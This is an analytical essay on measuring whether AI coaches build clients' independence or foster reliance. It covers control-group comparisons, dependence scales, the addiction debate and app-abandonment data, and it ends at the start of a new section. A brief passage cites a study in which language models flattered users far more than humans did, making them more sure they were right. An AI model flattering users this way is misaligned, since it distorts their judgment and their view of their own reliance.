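# Measuring whether AI coaches build client independence or foster reliance

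## What independence from an AI coach means and how to express it as a number

An AI coach is a conversational AI system that helps a person set and pursue their own goals. It may ask what the person wants from the next six months, help them make a plan, check on progress each week and suggest changes when the plan slips. Companies sell products for this purpose, and many people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT in the same way. The client is the person being coached, as in human coaching.

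Months of coaching can make a client better at managing their own goals, or leave them no better at it, with plans that work only while the coach is there. During the coaching, these two clients look much alike, because both have sensible plans, follow them, and would probably rate the product highly. Telling them apart requires measuring how well each manages alone and comparing the result with an appropriate baseline.

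### Coaching and the systems that offer it

Coaching has no agreed definition, as Potel and Kumashiro (2026) acknowledge in *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, their review of studies from education and health. They count a system as coaching when the exchange goes beyond factual queries and supports at least one of these functions: clarifying a goal, self-reflection, feedback, action planning, motivation or behavior change. For example, a chatbot asked how far a beginner should run in a week starts to coach when it asks why the person wants to run and which evenings are free, rather than only giving a distance. In *Can AI Chatbots Provide Coaching in Engineering?*, Qadir, Attique and colleagues (2026) distinguish coaching from teaching, which delivers content, and tutoring, which corrects problems. They describe coaching as helping people clarify goals, reflect on experience and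 direct their own growth.

Several of these definitions already include independence. Terblanche (2020), in *A design framework to create Artificial Intelligence Coaches*, proposed "AI Coaching" as the name for autonomous agents that replace or assist human coaches in organizations. Terblanche adopted a definition of coaching as promoting "desirable and sustainable change", and listed helping clients develop a self-coaching approach as something a chatbot could do. The same paper cites an early worry about autonomy, that a system which suggests actions may end up steering the client's decisions. *Beyond Chat* (2025) describes the coach role for language models as guided skill development, with the model as scaffolding. Asking whether a coach leaves the client more capable therefore tests it against what these definitions say a coach should do. Potel and Kumashiro's rule is looser. It counts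 support for "action planning" as coaching whether the client or the coach ends up writing the plan, a difference that matters a good deal for the client's independence.

The systems fall into roughly four kinds. Scripted coaches follow prewritten rules. They descend from ELIZA, a 1966 program that used pattern matching to turn people's sentences back into questions. Simple versions still appear in studies: Potel and Kumashiro describe a rules-based "digital coach" that raised physical activity in a ten-week pilot, though the effects did not last into autonomous use. Hybrid coaches combine a script, which can set the order of the conversation, with a model that supplies the wording. (Some researchers also use "hybrid" for a chatbot that works alongside a human coach.) Purpose-built language-model coaches generate their replies freely within a role set by a developer. Khan Academy's Khanmigo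 and Coursera Coach are commercial examples from education, and *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* (2026) draws on 4,352 messages that university students exchanged with a wellbeing coach of this kind in one week.

General assistants used as coaches are the fourth kind, and the one researchers know least about. Potel and Kumashiro found hardly any empirical studies of people using general-purpose models for coaching, so they had to rely on research into purpose-built chatbots, some of it more than five years old. Coaching from a general assistant is also harder to measure. A purpose-built coach has a clear start date and its own log, and it can be switched off. With a general assistant, coaching is mixed in with requests for things like recipes and emails, and a client who loses access to one assistant can open another within a minute.

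### One client, one goal, four steps

Goal self-management means choosing a goal, planning how to reach it, monitoring progress and adjusting the plan. Suppose a client who has never run further than five kilometers wants to finish a half marathon in October. Choosing the goal includes deciding that finishing matters more than her time and that the goal is worth three evenings a week. She plans by counting back from the race, deciding how fast the long run should grow and leaving room for a holiday in August. She monitors her training and, in week five, sees from her notes that she has missed every Thursday run and that her shins hurt on Mondays. She then adjusts the plan, perhaps by moving Thursday's run to Saturday and cutting the distance for two weeks. The adjusted plan also needs monitoring, so the steps form a cycle. Education researchers use the closely related idea of self-regulated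 learning, which includes goal setting, monitoring and choice of strategy. *Ceci n'est pas une explication* (2026), on AI feedback in language learning, contrasts it with passive reliance.

An AI coach can take part in each step in very different ways. In week five, it can ask the client what keeps getting in the way on Thursdays and wait for her answer, or it can detect the missed runs and issue a new schedule before she has noticed the pattern. The second approach is offloading, which means the coach takes over a step that the client could do or learn to do. The two approaches look the same in the training log because both end with a revised plan.

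*Person-plus* (Perkins, 1993), an essay on how thinking spreads across people and their tools, describes what should happen to such steps over time. Perkins called the work of choosing and deciding the executive function. Learners typically hand it over to a teacher, a book or a program and gradually take it back as they gain mastery. In much of education, however, they never get it back. Schools choose nearly all the problems, then the assignments stop, and teachers wonder why former students see no use for what they learned. Perkins thought "lack of transfer" was partly a misdiagnosis here, because the students had never practiced choosing problems. The same can happen to the half-marathon client if the coach makes every adjustment, because she will have run the race without practicing making adjustments herself.

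*Exploring Large Language Model as an Interactive Sports Coach* (2025) documents a real case of this sort, in which one runner prepared for a half marathon with a language model. The paper acknowledges that a single subject cannot support general claims and calls for controlled studies with objective endpoints such as field tests. A field test at the end of coached training would still measure what the runner achieved with the coach. Measuring independence would require a separate score for how well the same runner would prepare for the next race alone.

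### Four scores and two subtractions

*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) distinguished effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person is using it, from effects *of* it, which remain when the person works without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* gives the example of a pianist who keeps better time while a metronome ticks but has not necessarily improved as a pianist.

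For coaching, four scores pin the distinction down. All of them record how well clients manage a goal, on one fixed scale (0 to 100, say) with the same marking rules throughout:

- the unaided score before coaching starts;
- the score with the coach, during use;
- the unaided score after a period of coaching;
- the unaided score, on that same later date, of comparable people who never had the coach. These people are the control group.

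"Unaided" means without the coach or any other AI system that could do the same steps, since otherwise the score would partly reflect how quickly clients find a substitute. Clients should keep their other usual tools, so a client who plans her week on a wall calendar should have it during the test. Perkins complained that schools let students study with texts and encyclopedias and then test "person plus paper and pencil", a condition unlike most of life.

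The scale also has to measure goal self-management itself. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that cognitive training improves performance on cognitive tasks, but the gains are highly task specific. A general test of memory or reasoning would therefore probably miss any effect, good or bad, that a coach has on planning. One workable scheme scores how well the client chooses, plans, monitors and adjusts a goal, with 25 points for each of the four steps. That seems fairer than scoring only whether the client reached the goal, because a sprained ankle can stop a client who managed the goal well.

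Two subtractions then give the quantities of interest:

*independence gain = unaided score after coaching − control group's unaided score on the same date*

*assistance gap = score with the coach − unaided score after coaching*

Here they are for two invented coaches. The clients of both started at 50, and so did the control group.

| | Coach A | Coach B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before | 50 | 50 |
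| With the coach | 80 | 85 |
| Unaided, after | 62 | 50 |
| Control group, unaided, same date | 55 | 55 |
| Before-and-after change | +12 | 0 |
| Independence gain | +7 | −5 |
| Assistance gap | 18 | 35 |

Coach B's clients score higher than coach A's during use, 85 to 80, but they end up worse off alone than if they had never used the product. When they repeat the opening test without the coach, they score 50, as they did at the start. Over the same months, people without any coach went from 50 to 55, as people do when they have to manage their own goals and, for example, start writing deadlines down after forgetting one. Coach B's clients missed those 5 points of ordinary learning. An evaluator without a control group would see only that their score had not changed, and would conclude that the coach taught them nothing but did no damage.

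*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI use does to people's own abilities, reports a useful distinction between deskilling, the loss of a competence someone already had, and never-skilling, the failure to acquire one. Coach B is a case of never-skilling, which definitions that use the client's own past as the baseline miss. For example, *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) describes dependence as arising when people need a language model for tasks they could previously complete on their own, but Coach B's clients can still do everything they could do before. Under a rule of thumb in *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025), AI may be passing on useful practice if unaided and assisted performance both rise, while the person's fallback capacity is eroding if assisted output rises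 and unaided performance weakens. This rule also misses Coach B's clients, because their unaided score did not change.

Experiments have produced the coach B pattern with real people. Riva and colleagues describe one in which a GPT-4 tutor raised high-school students' practice grades by 48%, but the students then did 17% worse than controls in an exam without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a similar negative result on arithmetic and reading after only 10 to 15 minutes of help. AI can also improve unaided performance. Riva and colleagues cite a study in which ordinary generative AI raised undergraduates' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. These studies show that a negative independence gain can happen, but they provide little evidence of how often coaching causes one, because none concerned goals that people had set for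 themselves.

The two subtractions add up in a way that is worth writing out:

*score with the coach − control group's score = assistance gap + independence gain*

For coach A that is 80 − 55 = 25, made up of 18 points of assistance and 7 of independence. For coach B it is 85 − 55 = 30, made up of 35 points of assistance and −5 of independence. Coach B's clients gain more while they use it, but the whole advantage comes from assistance, which ends when they stop using the coach.

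The assistance gap alone can't show whether a coach harms its clients. If coach A's developer improved the product so that clients scored 95 with it and still scored 62 without it, the gap would grow from 18 to 33, but nobody would be worse off. A useless coach has a gap of zero. The gap is worth knowing because it measures how far clients' scores would drop if the coach were unavailable, but showing harm requires a comparison with the control group.

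The independence gain also has limits. It can be measured only for groups, because nobody can observe the same client both after six months of coaching and after six months without it. An individual can therefore learn her assistance gap but not her independence gain. A group average can also hide opposite results. In a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, described by Riva and colleagues, the benefit on a later unassisted task was concentrated among senior lawyers, while juniors on average gained nothing. The simple subtraction also assumes that both groups started at the same level. If the control group had started at 53, it would have risen by only 2 points, and the fairer estimate of coach B's effect would be −2 (a change of 0 minus a change of 2).

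A before-and-after comparison can also mislead in the other direction. The best-known field evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. After AI assistance became routine, experienced doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that critics doubt that this shows deskilling because the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study included only nineteen doctors, and other outcomes did not significantly decline. The study had no comparison group of doctors who went without AI over the same period, so it can't show how much of the fall AI caused.

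### When reliance is harmful

Coach A's clients score 18 points higher with the coach than without it, and many of them will sensibly keep using it. Reliance means continuing to use the coach for part of the work of managing goals, and it is neutral in itself. It becomes harmful reliance if it leaves clients less able to manage goals than they would have been without the coach, or if they would reject it on reflection. These two tests sometimes give different results.

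A calendar passes both tests. People with calendars probably remember fewer appointments than they would without one, but hardly anyone minds. The calendar stores the results of planning, and its owner still does the planning. Riva and colleagues distinguish offloading a task from offloading the practice that builds a skill, and they consider only the second a reason for concern.

Scores are harder to judge for clients with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a condition that often makes it hard to plan ahead and keep track of time. Suppose these clients score 40 unaided at the start, 75 with a coach and 41 unaided a year later, and that similar people without a coach also reach 41. The assistance gap is 34, almost the same as coach B's, and the independence gain is zero. These clients have lost nothing by relying on the coach, and their lives run much better while they do, so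 pushing them to stop would be cruel and pointless. The risk is that low expectations become an excuse for never checking whether a particular client could take over one of the steps.

Managing a chronic illness has no end date, so a client with type 1 diabetes who uses a coach to fit meals and exercise around insulin may want it for life. But a weekend without the coach could put her in hospital, whereas the half-marathon client would miss a training run. Her independence is therefore better measured by whether her unaided score stays above some safe minimum, which a respectable average gain across all clients does not show.

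An executive may be able to plan well but prefer not to. Perkins describes an almost identical case, in which a manager learns to cede executive function to capable subordinates, and he considers this a normal direction for learning to take. If the executive's ability to plan holds up, there is nothing to object to. If after two years it has dropped below that of comparable executives, the tests disagree, because she is less able than she would have been but is content with the arrangement. It seems best to report both facts. People often accept losses knowingly, and her consent gives her the final say on whether to continue. But it does not change the −5 to 0, and it only counts as consent if someone has told her about the −5.

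### Asking what the client would endorse

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Anthropic sets out the character and behavior it wants from its Claude models, gives a version of the test of considered judgment: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". Its example is someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. The document makes an exception for a person who has expressed a desire to improve their own abilities, and for other cases where the model can reasonably infer that dependence is not in the person's interest.

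In coaching, the exception may apply more often than the rule, because people who look for a coach have often said that they want to get better at something. What they want to get better at may still be unclear. The half-marathon client may want to learn to train herself, or she may just want to finish in October. Only she can say which, so it is best to ask her before the coaching starts.

Anthropic wrote the sentence to guide a model's conduct, so turning it into a measurement takes some work. Asking clients whether they are happy to go on using the coach is not enough, since a yes may mean only that they enjoy the product. Clients also need facts to reflect on, so Coach B's clients would first have to be told that people like them score about 85 with the coach and 50 without it, and that similar people who never had it score 55. They could then say whether they want this arrangement.

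Even when well-informed clients approve of relying on an AI coach, the coach may have helped form that judgment. Potel and Kumashiro summarize a study of 11 language models whose responses affirmed people 49% more than human responses did. Participants rated the more flattering responses higher, trusted them more and were more likely to come back, and a single exposure left them more convinced that they had been in the right. The Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, a critique of Anthropic's document, warns that "flattery changes the user". *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on AI and people's sense of self, lists agency and autonomy among its four areas of ethical risk. None of this work measured whether coaches inflate their clients' approval of relying on them, so the size of any such bias is unknown.

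The direction of the bias is easier to guess. A flattering coach probably pushes clients toward answering yes, so a no is more informative. Evaluators can reduce the bias by writing down what the client hopes to be able to do alone before the coaching starts, asking the question again after the client has spent some weeks away from the coach, and having someone other than the coach ask it. I doubt these steps remove the bias entirely, because the client's whole idea of a good plan may have come from the coach.

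### If the coach is always there

Measuring independence assumes that it matters how clients do alone, and a reasonable person can deny it. If a client will always have the coach, there may be no reason to test her without it. Perkins's equivalent access hypothesis holds that what counts is how readily a person can get at knowledge, not whether it is stored inside or outside the head. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), by the philosopher Andy Clark, argues similarly that building hybrid thinking systems, part biological and part not, is basic human nature. This view draws on a thought experiment by Clark and David Chalmers, which *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* retells. Inga remembers where the Museum of Modern Art is. Otto, whose memory is impaired, looks the address up in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers hold that both of them believe the museum is on 53rd Street. By the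 same reasoning, 85 is the true score of a client of coach B, and her score without the coach is as irrelevant as Otto's would be without his notebook.

Arithmetic partly supports the objection. If the coach is available for a share *p* of the occasions when a client has to manage a goal, her average score is *p* times her score with the coach plus (1 − *p*) times her unaided score, which is 62 + 18*p* for coach A and 50 + 35*p* for coach B. Coach B gives the higher average once *p* exceeds 12/17, or about 71%, and is better than no coach at all (55) once *p* exceeds one in seven. Coach B does lower her unaided score by 5 points, but this affects her only when the coach is absent, so a client with constant access would do best with coach B.

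So the dispute is partly about how large *p* is, and Perkins, who named the hypothesis, gives good reasons to think it is smaller than it looks. He made an exception to his own principle for what he called higher-order knowledge, the strategies that guide other thinking. His examples from daily life include decision making and self-management. People use such knowledge more or less continuously, whereas a formula they check once a month can stay in a book. Higher-order knowledge is also compact and changes slowly, so it is easy to remember, and people need it in many settings. The half-marathon client, for example, decides whether to run while she stands at the door in the rain, when she could consult the coach but mostly won't.

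A coach is also less like part of the client's mind than Otto's notebook is of his. *Reclaim your extended mind* quotes the conditions that Clark and Chalmers set in 1998 for a notebook to count as part of someone's mind. The notebook must be constantly there and easy to consult, its owner must automatically endorse its contents, and the contents must be there because the owner consciously endorsed them earlier. A coach fails the last condition because it generates advice that the client has never considered. Automatic endorsement is then dangerous, because a client who accepts each plan without checking it can't notice a bad one. Riva and colleagues warn that a joint system can perform better while people lose the abilities they need to supervise or replace it. On this argument, some unaided ability matters even when *p* is 1, because the score of 85 depends on the client being able to tell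 when the coach is wrong.

Clients can also lose access when a subscription lapses or a company withdraws a product, and the lost ability does not come back by itself. *AI Debris* (2026) makes this point about organizations, which often expect human capability to return once they remove an AI system, then find they lack the skilled staff and confidence to do the work. A client of coach B who loses access starts again from 50 and has to begin the practice that people without a coach began months earlier.

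## What questionnaires can and cannot show about a client's dependence

An evaluator has to watch clients manage a goal without the coach to get an unaided score, which takes weeks. A questionnaire takes ten minutes, so most researchers start with one. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that almost all relied on surveys and only one used an observation rubric. Questionnaires can provide useful information about what clients achieved and how capable they feel, but they don't measure how well clients manage a goal without the coach.

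### Goals, confidence and self-regulation

Coaching researchers often use goal attainment ratings. In a common version, the client lists her goals, rates the difficulty of each from 1 (very easy) to 4 (very difficult), and later estimates what percentage of each she has achieved. The researcher multiplies the two numbers for each goal and averages the products. Suppose the half-marathon client rates the race 3 and later estimates that she is 60% of the way there. She also rates filing her tax return 1, and she has finished it. The products are 180 and 100, so her score is 140.

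The weighting stops clients from scoring well by picking trivial goals, but it also rewards them for deciding that their goals were hard. If she rates both goals one point higher at the end, her score jumps to 220 although she has done nothing more. Dividing by total difficulty instead of the number of goals mostly fixes this (the score moves only from 70 to 73), and keeping the original difficulty ratings fixes it completely. A bigger problem is that the score doesn't depend on who managed the goal. Coach B writes every plan for its clients, yet they could easily outscore coach A's.

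Two well-known scales measure confidence. The General Self-Efficacy scale, by Ralf Schwarzer and Matthias Jerusalem, has ten statements such as "I can usually handle whatever comes my way". Clients rate each from 1 to 4, for a total between 10 and 40. The Adult Hope Scale, by C. R. Snyder and colleagues, is closer to goal self-management. Four of its statements concern the drive to pursue goals ("I energetically pursue my goals") and four concern finding routes to them ("I can think of many ways to get out of a jam"). Clients usually rate these eight from 1 to 8, for a total between 8 and 64, and four more statements are unscored filler. However, a client can think of many ways forward without any of them being good. Neither scale covers monitoring.

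Of the three scales, the Short Self-Regulation Questionnaire fits the four steps best. It has 31 statements rated from 1 to 5, including "I usually keep track of my progress toward my goals" and, scored in reverse, "I get easily distracted from my plans". But a client whose coach sends her a progress chart every Sunday can truthfully agree that she keeps track, even though the coach does the tracking. Good coaching can also lower her score, because she may judge herself more strictly once she has learned what keeping track involves. Psychologists call this response shift. A partial remedy is to have her rate herself twice at the end, once as she is now and once as she thinks she was at the start.

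All three scales are older than AI coaches, and their wording leaves unclear whether clients should count help when they answer. A client of coach B might agree that she can handle whatever comes her way, even if she can do so only with the coach on her phone. Evaluators can present each statement twice, once "with the coach" and once "if the coach were unavailable for a month". Published norms don't apply to the altered wording, but the difference between the two answers is the client's own estimate of her assistance gap. Evaluators can then compare that estimate with the measured gap.

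### Why confidence can rise when ability does not

People judge their abilities largely by their results. After six months of coaching, a client may have run her race and filed her taxes on time, but she doesn't see how either would have gone without the coach. She would naturally feel more capable, whether she or the coach did the planning.

*Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) quotes a software intern who said that with AI he felt capable of anything, perhaps even of sending a rocket to NASA, then added, "But without it, no." He could honestly give very high or very low answers on a self-efficacy scale, depending on whether he imagined working with AI or without it. The paper also describes a laboratory experiment, still in progress, by Mahmoud and colleagues. Programming students who used ChatGPT felt more confident during the task but reported lower confidence about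 applying the same skills later without it.

Confidence can also fall without a loss of ability. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) quotes a young adult who felt almost helpless without a chatbot but knew, logically, that they could learn new things without one. In the literature that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, one study found that dependent participants doubted their skills when they could not use AI, but two studies of actual skills gave conflicting results. A drop in self-efficacy is therefore weak evidence of lost skill. It still matters, because a client who doubts herself is less likely to try managing the next goal alone.

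### What the AI dependence scales contain

Researchers have recently published many scales of dependence on AI. Goh, Hartanto and Majeed introduced the Generative AI Dependency Scale in 2025. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of AI use, they developed it in six studies with 1,333 participants and found three factors, meaning groups of items whose answers tend to rise and fall together. Of the 11 items, three concern preoccupation with AI, four negative consequences, and four withdrawal, meaning distress when AI is unavailable. Alkan, Boduroğlu and Yıgıter (2026), in *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale*, found the same three factors among 640 people in Turkey. Any client whose AI coach is effective would agree with the sample item given in *Generative AI dependency and perceived learning outcomes among university students*, "My decisions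 are often influenced by generative AI."

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) presented the 22-item AI Dependence Scale (AIDep-22) in *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*. The scale has four factors, and *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* gives an example of each. Emotional dependence includes feeling "uneasy or insecure without the help of AI", and functional dependence includes delegating almost all academic tasks to AI because it does them faster and better. The example for cognitive dependence is "I often ask AI for answers directly without thinking for myself first", and the example for loss of control is trying to cut down without lasting success. The cognitive item comes closest to describing offloading, and an evaluator could adapt it by replacing "answers" with "a plan".

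The same paper reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93 for the whole scale. Alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of items, with values near 1 meaning high consistency. A set of items could reach 0.93 while measuring enthusiasm for AI rather than dependence, though evaluators often take a high alpha as a sign that a scale works.

Two other instruments suit coaching better. The LLM-D12, the subject of *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, separates instrumental dependence (needing a model for tasks and decisions) from relational dependence, such as seeking comfort or companionship. This distinction is useful because measures built on addiction symptoms may confound emotional with functional dependence, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. The second instrument, a scale by Hou and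 colleagues, measures reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use of AI in problem solving. *Beyond AI Literacy* reports that Hou and colleagues derived these four factors from 800 responses, then checked them on another 730 and on 1,173 from a second activity. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) criticizes Hou and colleagues for naming the factors only after the statistical analysis had produced them, instead of testing a predicted structure.

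Even a well-built dependence scale can't be used to calculate an independence gain, because people in the control group have no coach to feel anxious about losing. High scores also don't necessarily indicate harmful reliance. The clients with ADHD in the earlier example would have good reason to feel uneasy about losing their coach, although relying on it hasn't reduced their abilities. A client of coach B who has never tried planning alone may feel no unease.

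Some studies don't measure the kind of dependence they set out to study. Dagnino and colleagues compared each study's definition with its questionnaire items. Of seven classifiable studies that defined the problem as cognitive overreliance, two used items about cognitive reliance, three used items about addictive or compulsive behavior, and two used mixed or unclear items. One published scale has a factor called "functional dependence" that the reviewers thought mostly reflects trust in what the AI produces.

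Two questionnaires can also correlate because their items overlap. *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students* (2026) relates a nine-item version of the AIDep-22 to students' belief in their academic abilities. One of the nine items is about feeling less confident without confirmation from AI, so the overlap alone produces some correlation between the two measures. A coaching study that paired a dependence scale with a self-efficacy scale would have the same problem.

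### The dispute over addiction

Many of these items come from addiction research. Dagnino and colleagues traced scales to questionnaires about smartphones, social media and computers, and one study took seven items from a fast-food addiction scale. *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency* adapts the 20-item Internet Addiction Test but defines the result as functional and cognitive reliance "rather than pathological addiction". One of its items describes AI as an indispensable part of the respondent's "external brain". Andy Clark, the philosopher of hybrid thinking, could agree with that item without seeing a problem, and his answer would raise his dependence score.

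Ciudad-Fernández, Von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, reject the addiction label on current evidence. They count at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction, all modeled on the criteria for substance use disorder. In their view, calling a behavior addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, which research on chatbots has not provided. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, also does not treat the problem as an established diagnosis. Dagnino and colleagues argue that researchers who import addiction criteria assume that heavy AI use has the same structure as gambling or gaming, when they should test whether it does.

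Some people do describe something that sounds like addiction. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports on a study of 334 Reddit posts in which people wrote that they could not stop thinking about a chatbot or became anxious when they tried to quit, and one described chest pain. These posts are evidence that the problem exists, but we can't tell from them how common it is, since people who are untroubled by their chatbots rarely write about it. The main patterns were fantasy role play, emotional attachment and endless question-and-answer loops. Only the last looks much like coaching.

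Attachment is similarly hard to establish with a questionnaire. As *Human-AI attachment* explains, an attachment figure in the classical sense comforts a person in distress and serves as a secure base for confident exploration. The person also seeks closeness to that figure and suffers on separation. Agreeing that "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend", an item Dagnino and colleagues found in one study, doesn't establish any of this. Because a secure base is supposed to make people bolder, a client who was attached to her coach in this sense might be growing more independent. An evaluator therefore shouldn't count attachment as harm without checking how it affects her behavior.

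Addiction items are still useful in a coaching evaluation as a safety screen. A client who has repeatedly failed to cut down, or whose use is damaging her work or relationships, needs help whatever her unaided score. But adding these items to a measure of independence would be a mistake, because frequent use is a warning sign in the addiction model, while a client in week five of half-marathon training may use the coach often just because she is following the program.

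### Who says they are dependent

Milton and colleagues compared dependence scales with how people described themselves. They surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four, about a quarter, agreed somewhat or strongly that they were dependent on AI, yet as a group these 74 scored on the "disagree" side of every AI dependence measure. Their median answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 on a four-point scale, against 1 for everyone else. Answers to that item correlated with self-described dependence at 0.44. So people who considered themselves dependent tended to score higher, but an evaluator who set the threshold at the middle of the scale would miss many of them.

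The participants seem to have meant something different by "dependence". They described turning to AI constantly and for everything, using it to save time, and delegating learning, decisions and the handling of emotions to it. Many felt that their abilities were fading. One participant reported needing to talk to a chatbot before making a decision, which is much closer to offloading than to craving. The participants' own view isn't conclusive either, because nobody tested whether their abilities had declined.

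How often participants used chatbots correlated with felt dependence at 0.53, more strongly than any item on the dependence scales did. The dependent group typically used chatbots several times a day and the others several times a week. Session length was not significantly related to felt dependence. Participants estimated their own use, so these figures link one self-report to another. A company that runs a coach could easily compare dependence scores with its logs, but such comparisons appear to be missing for functional dependence. The dependent group also agreed more strongly that they used chatbots to improve their abilities, which should worry coaching companies because people can evidently want to learn and still feel dependent.

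People who see dependence around them may not see it in themselves. Bastos and Ribeiro interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, and nearly all said that AI creates dependence but denied that it had happened to them. One called colleagues "hostage to a prompt" but said he was not dependent. The two exceptions were a developer who feared feeling lost in complex situations and an intern who said that even switching from Claude to GPT would wreck him.

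Some of the denials may be accurate. One intern said he did not use AI at work, and others reviewed everything it produced or practiced without it. Thirteen people recruited largely through personal contacts could also be unusually careful by chance. But the interviews took place in a profession where admitting dependence may sound like admitting incompetence, whereas Milton and colleagues used an anonymous online form. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that anonymity explains their different results. Still, it takes little effort to keep clients' answers from their employer and the coach's developer, and to leave the word "dependent" out of the questions.

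People who know the client can also report on the client's dependence. One item in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency* concerns whether people around the respondent have said that the respondent can't work or think without AI. An evaluator could ask a manager or partner this directly, although their ratings may differ from the client's.

### How often clients depend on human coaches

A figure for dependence on an AI coach is hard to interpret without a comparison. Schermuly and Graßmann (2016), in *Die Analyse von Nebenwirkungen von Coaching für Klienten aus einer qualitativen Perspektive*, bring together two German surveys on the side effects of human business coaching. They define side effects as harmful or unwanted effects on the client that coaching causes directly, whether or not the client reaches the goal. In one survey, 123 coaches reported on their most recently completed coaching,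 and in the other, 111 clients reported on coaching they had finished within the past year.

| Side effect | Reported by coaches | Reported by clients |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of any kind | 57% | 68% |
| Dependence on the coach | 12% | 10% |
| Reduced sense of competence | 10% | 17% |
| Reduced sense of self-determination | 4% | 6% |

Roughly one coaching in nine therefore produced dependence that the respondent noticed and considered unwelcome. Clients reported more of most side effects than coaches did, but slightly less dependence. This is weak evidence that clients are reluctant to admit dependence, because the coaches and clients were describing different coachings and the gap is only two percentage points. With samples of this size, each figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

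The 10 to 12% figure can serve as a baseline if evaluators ask clients of an AI coach the same question, but it doesn't set an acceptable level. Human coaching usually ends after an agreed number of sessions, and the coach isn't available at all hours, so dependence has less opportunity to develop. The definition also covers only unwanted effects, so it leaves out clients who are content to depend on a coach.

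Clients who rated their relationship with the coach more highly reported fewer side effects, both in the first survey and among the 42 who answered again eight weeks later. Good relationships may prevent side effects, or clients may be reluctant to blame a coach they like. The second explanation would be a serious problem for evaluating AI coaches, since a developer can make a coach more likable without making it better at coaching.

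### Asking what the client did alone last week

Questions about recent events avoid some of these problems. A client may not know whether she is dependent, but she can probably remember whether she had decided on Thursday's run before she consulted the AI coach. The following questions cover the four steps of goal self-management over the last seven days.

| Step | Question | Done alone if |
|---|---|---|
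| Choosing | Did you take up or drop a goal? Who first suggested it? | The client suggested and decided it |
| Planning | Did you plan your week? What had you decided before asking for help? | She had a workable plan already |
| Monitoring | Did you check your progress? What prompted you? | She checked without a reminder |
| Adjusting | Did you change a plan? Who noticed the problem, and who chose the change? | She did both |

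The score is the share of steps the client did alone, counting only those she had reason to do. A client who planned her own week, checked her progress after a reminder from the coach, and had no reason to choose or change a goal would score one out of two. A single week provides little information, but eight weeks give a usable average. People in the control group can answer the same questions, since "help" can come from a friend or a book as well as a coach, so researchers can compare the two groups on the same date.

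The questions also have limits. A client can do every step alone and still do it badly. The executive who plans well but prefers to delegate would score close to zero without having lost any ability, so a low score is only a reason to test her unaided. Clients also forget, may give the answer they think the evaluator wants, and are often unaware of how much they hand over to the coach. Concrete questions handle these problems better than statements about feelings because evaluators can check some of the answers. For example, if a client says she had planned her runs before she opened the coach on Sunday evening, her first message that evening should contain a plan.

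## Reading usage data: when falling use means success

The company that runs an AI coach automatically records when each client opens it. These records cost less than questionnaires and don't depend on the client's memory, but they are hard to interpret. Suppose the half-marathon client opens her coach five times a week in May and once every two weeks by September. This is usage tapering, a fall in how often or how much a client uses the coach.

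A client training for a race may stop using her AI coach for at least four reasons that look the same in the log. She may have learned to plan her own training. This is graduation, which means stopping or cutting use because she now manages without the coach. She may have lost interest and stopped without gaining that ability, which is dropout. She may also have moved the whole conversation to another assistant, or hurt her knee and withdrawn from the race.

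### What app studies count as abandonment

Researchers who study health apps mostly treat stopping as failure. *When and Why Adults Abandon Lifestyle Behavior and Mental Health Mobile Apps* (2024) reviews 18 studies of apps used in everyday life, with 525,824 participants. A median of about 70% had stopped within 100 days, with the steepest losses at the start. The studies used different definitions of stopping, including 7 days, 14 days and four weeks without activity. A client who consults her AI coach every second Sunday would count as having stopped under the 7-day definition but not under the four-week one.

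The review also lists 22 reasons for stopping, in six categories. Most are complaints, such as lost data, hidden costs and annoying notifications. But some people had achieved their goal or no longer needed to track anything, and others had tried several apps and kept the best one. Thirteen of the studies measured when people stopped and six examined why, but only one did both, so the share of the 70% who left because they had succeeded is unknown. All 18 studies were published between 2014 and 2022, before coaching by language models was common, so the 70% is only a rough guide to how quickly clients leave an AI coach.

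Researchers often don't say what counts as good use. *Mechanisms of Engagement With Mobile Health Apps for Adults With Long-Term Conditions* (Baykoca, Hurtado Barbeito et al., 2026) examined 19 systematic reviews. Fourteen never defined engagement, and the other five equated it with usage or adherence. None measured effective engagement, the amount and kind of use a person needs to get the intended result. By that standard, a client who learns the coach's method in six weeks and then leaves has engaged enough.

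Eight of the 19 reviews looked for a link between use and health, and seven found that people who used an app more did better. Five of those seven were of low or critically low quality. Even a solid correlation would be hard to interpret, because people who are doing well may find it easier to keep logging.

### Clients who leave once they are well enough

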